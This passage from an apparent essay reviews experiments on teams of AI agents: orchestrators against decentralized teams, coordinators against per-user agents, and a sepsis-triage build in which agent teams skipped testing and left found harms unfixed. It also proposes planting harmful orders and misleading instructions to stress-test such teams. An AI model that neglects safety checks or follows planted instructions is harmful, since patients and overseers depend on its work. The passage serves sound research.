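| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
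| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis splits into parts, such as company filings and news, which agents can research in parallel. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before, so dividing it among agents mostly adds messages. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will be useful for fewer of today's tasks as models improve.

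By the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report, independent teams fail 1.18 times as often as a single agent, centralized teams 1.01 times and decentralized teams 0.98 times. The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce, rather than how often the teams fail. The independent teams had no vote, so the experiment provides little evidence about redundancy. Checking one another's work seems to matter more than having an orchestrator, since the decentralized teams did at least as well as the centralized ones without one.

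An orchestrator can still save time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of up to five agents on coding tasks. When work was assigned in advance, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. When agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88 times.

Neither experiment tested what happens when messages fail. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested this in a simulation where four defenders guard a region against two or four intruders. In one team, one language model commanded all four defenders. In another, each defender's model influenced its bids for tasks, and a fixed auction procedure settled conflicts. A third team made the same kind of bids but had no auction, so two defenders might chase the same intruder.

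Intruders got through in 32% of runs against the commander's team, 29% against the team without an auction and 15% against the team with one. Removing the commander made almost no difference by itself, whereas adding the auction halved the failures. Bad communication also hurt the commander's team more. Its failure rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages got lost in bursts, 12 when one defender sent false reports and 18 when radio range was short, although the last estimate is very uncertain. The auction team's rate never changed by more than 5 points. These runs used a cheap model, and a stronger commander let intruders through 30 points less often when reports were false.

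### Safety as nobody's job

A controller can assign every part of a task and still leave nobody responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the builders had to choose between safety and cost. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which couldn't message each other.

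With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than 5 with two weaker models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore doesn't predict how safe a team will be on another task.

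Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coding agents in teams kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the single agent's average advantage across models from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

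The gap did not reliably close when agents reviewed one another's work, reported safety concerns to the manager, or were told that each was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 32 percentage points above the ordinary team's.

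This supports giving someone authority over the whole system, but not necessarily the central planner. The manager had no tools for editing the code, which may be why reporting problems to it achieved so little. All the agents were Claude models, and a Claude model also judged from the transcripts which agents had tested or fixed what. The safety score also reflects a choice about how many patients to treat, since a program that treats more patients catches more sepsis but costs more.

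### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents can also interfere with each other because they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the coordinator achieved better group outcomes in every setting than teams whose agents could exchange messages.

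In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for agents that could talk to each other and 7% for agents that couldn't. The coordinator had an advantage because it saw all the requests at once. But agents in larger teams were also less likely to act at all. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

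Messages didn't always help. At a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read and write shared patient notes, so they may have coordinated through these. In a third setting, personal assistants made group orders, and one user had a special request. The request had nearly always gone to the agent responsible for the order, but in a third to a half of the runs, that agent placed the order before the message had entered its working context.

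Changes to the teams removed much of their disadvantage. The Claude teams beat the coordinator with four or eight users, though not sixteen, once they had a lead that took no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions, which might have helped it too. For the personal assistants, blocking orders until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

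A perfect controller could have copied any of these teams, according to the information argument. The real coordinators were far from perfect, so a team with a good rule could beat them.

### Central policy, local execution

Central decisions suit agents that compete for a scarce resource, if one party can see all the requests and the agents can receive its decisions. Local decisions suit separate tasks, unreliable links, and urgent repairs. Many systems face both situations, so a central authority can set the policy and local agents can carry it out.

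Burgess and Canright's third model is a mixture of this kind for servers. Some evidence suggests that it also works for language models. In the fourth setting of Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, four agents shared a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. Without help, the Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92%. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead told them which change to drop, the team reached 97%. The Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone.

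A bad policy can still cause failures in the mixed design, but the company can reduce that risk by releasing each policy file in stages. Suppose one file in 100 is bad and a trial on five servers reveals 90% of the bad ones. Then only one file in 1,000 harms all 100 servers. The company can take the same precaution with a controller that pushes commands.

The servers could also prevent failures by testing each file and refusing any that would, for example, cut off their own access. But if all 100 servers run the same test, any mistake it misses gets past all of them. The company would do better to have some servers run a test that a different team wrote, and to stop the release whenever the two tests disagree. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that even then the two tests would miss some of the same mistakes.

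Central policy and local execution don't suit every task. A written policy can't replace messages in tasks like the two-alarm game, and it can't quickly stop a server that has lost contact.

### Testing the designs separately

The published comparisons change several features at once, so when one design does better, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator both assigns work and checks it, and Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator has all the information as well as all the authority.

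A better experiment would compare 16 versions of one system, covering every combination of four choices: whether a controller or the agents decide, whether execution is central or local, whether agents can refuse, and whether all agents use the same model. The researchers would give every version the same tasks and budget, then switch off the controller, make it issue a harmful order, drop messages, and plant a misleading sentence in the shared instructions.

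Burgess and Canright's analysis suggests that local execution should help when the controller is off, and that the power to refuse should make no difference in that case. Refusal should help against the harmful order, but less when all the agents use the same model, because they would tend to miss the same dangers. If agents that can refuse are no safer against harmful orders even when their models differ, the case for giving them a veto would be much weaker.

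Such an experiment could compare designs that fail once in a hundred or a thousand runs, but it couldn't show which design fails less often in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability such systems need. Even showing with 95% confidence that a design fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure.
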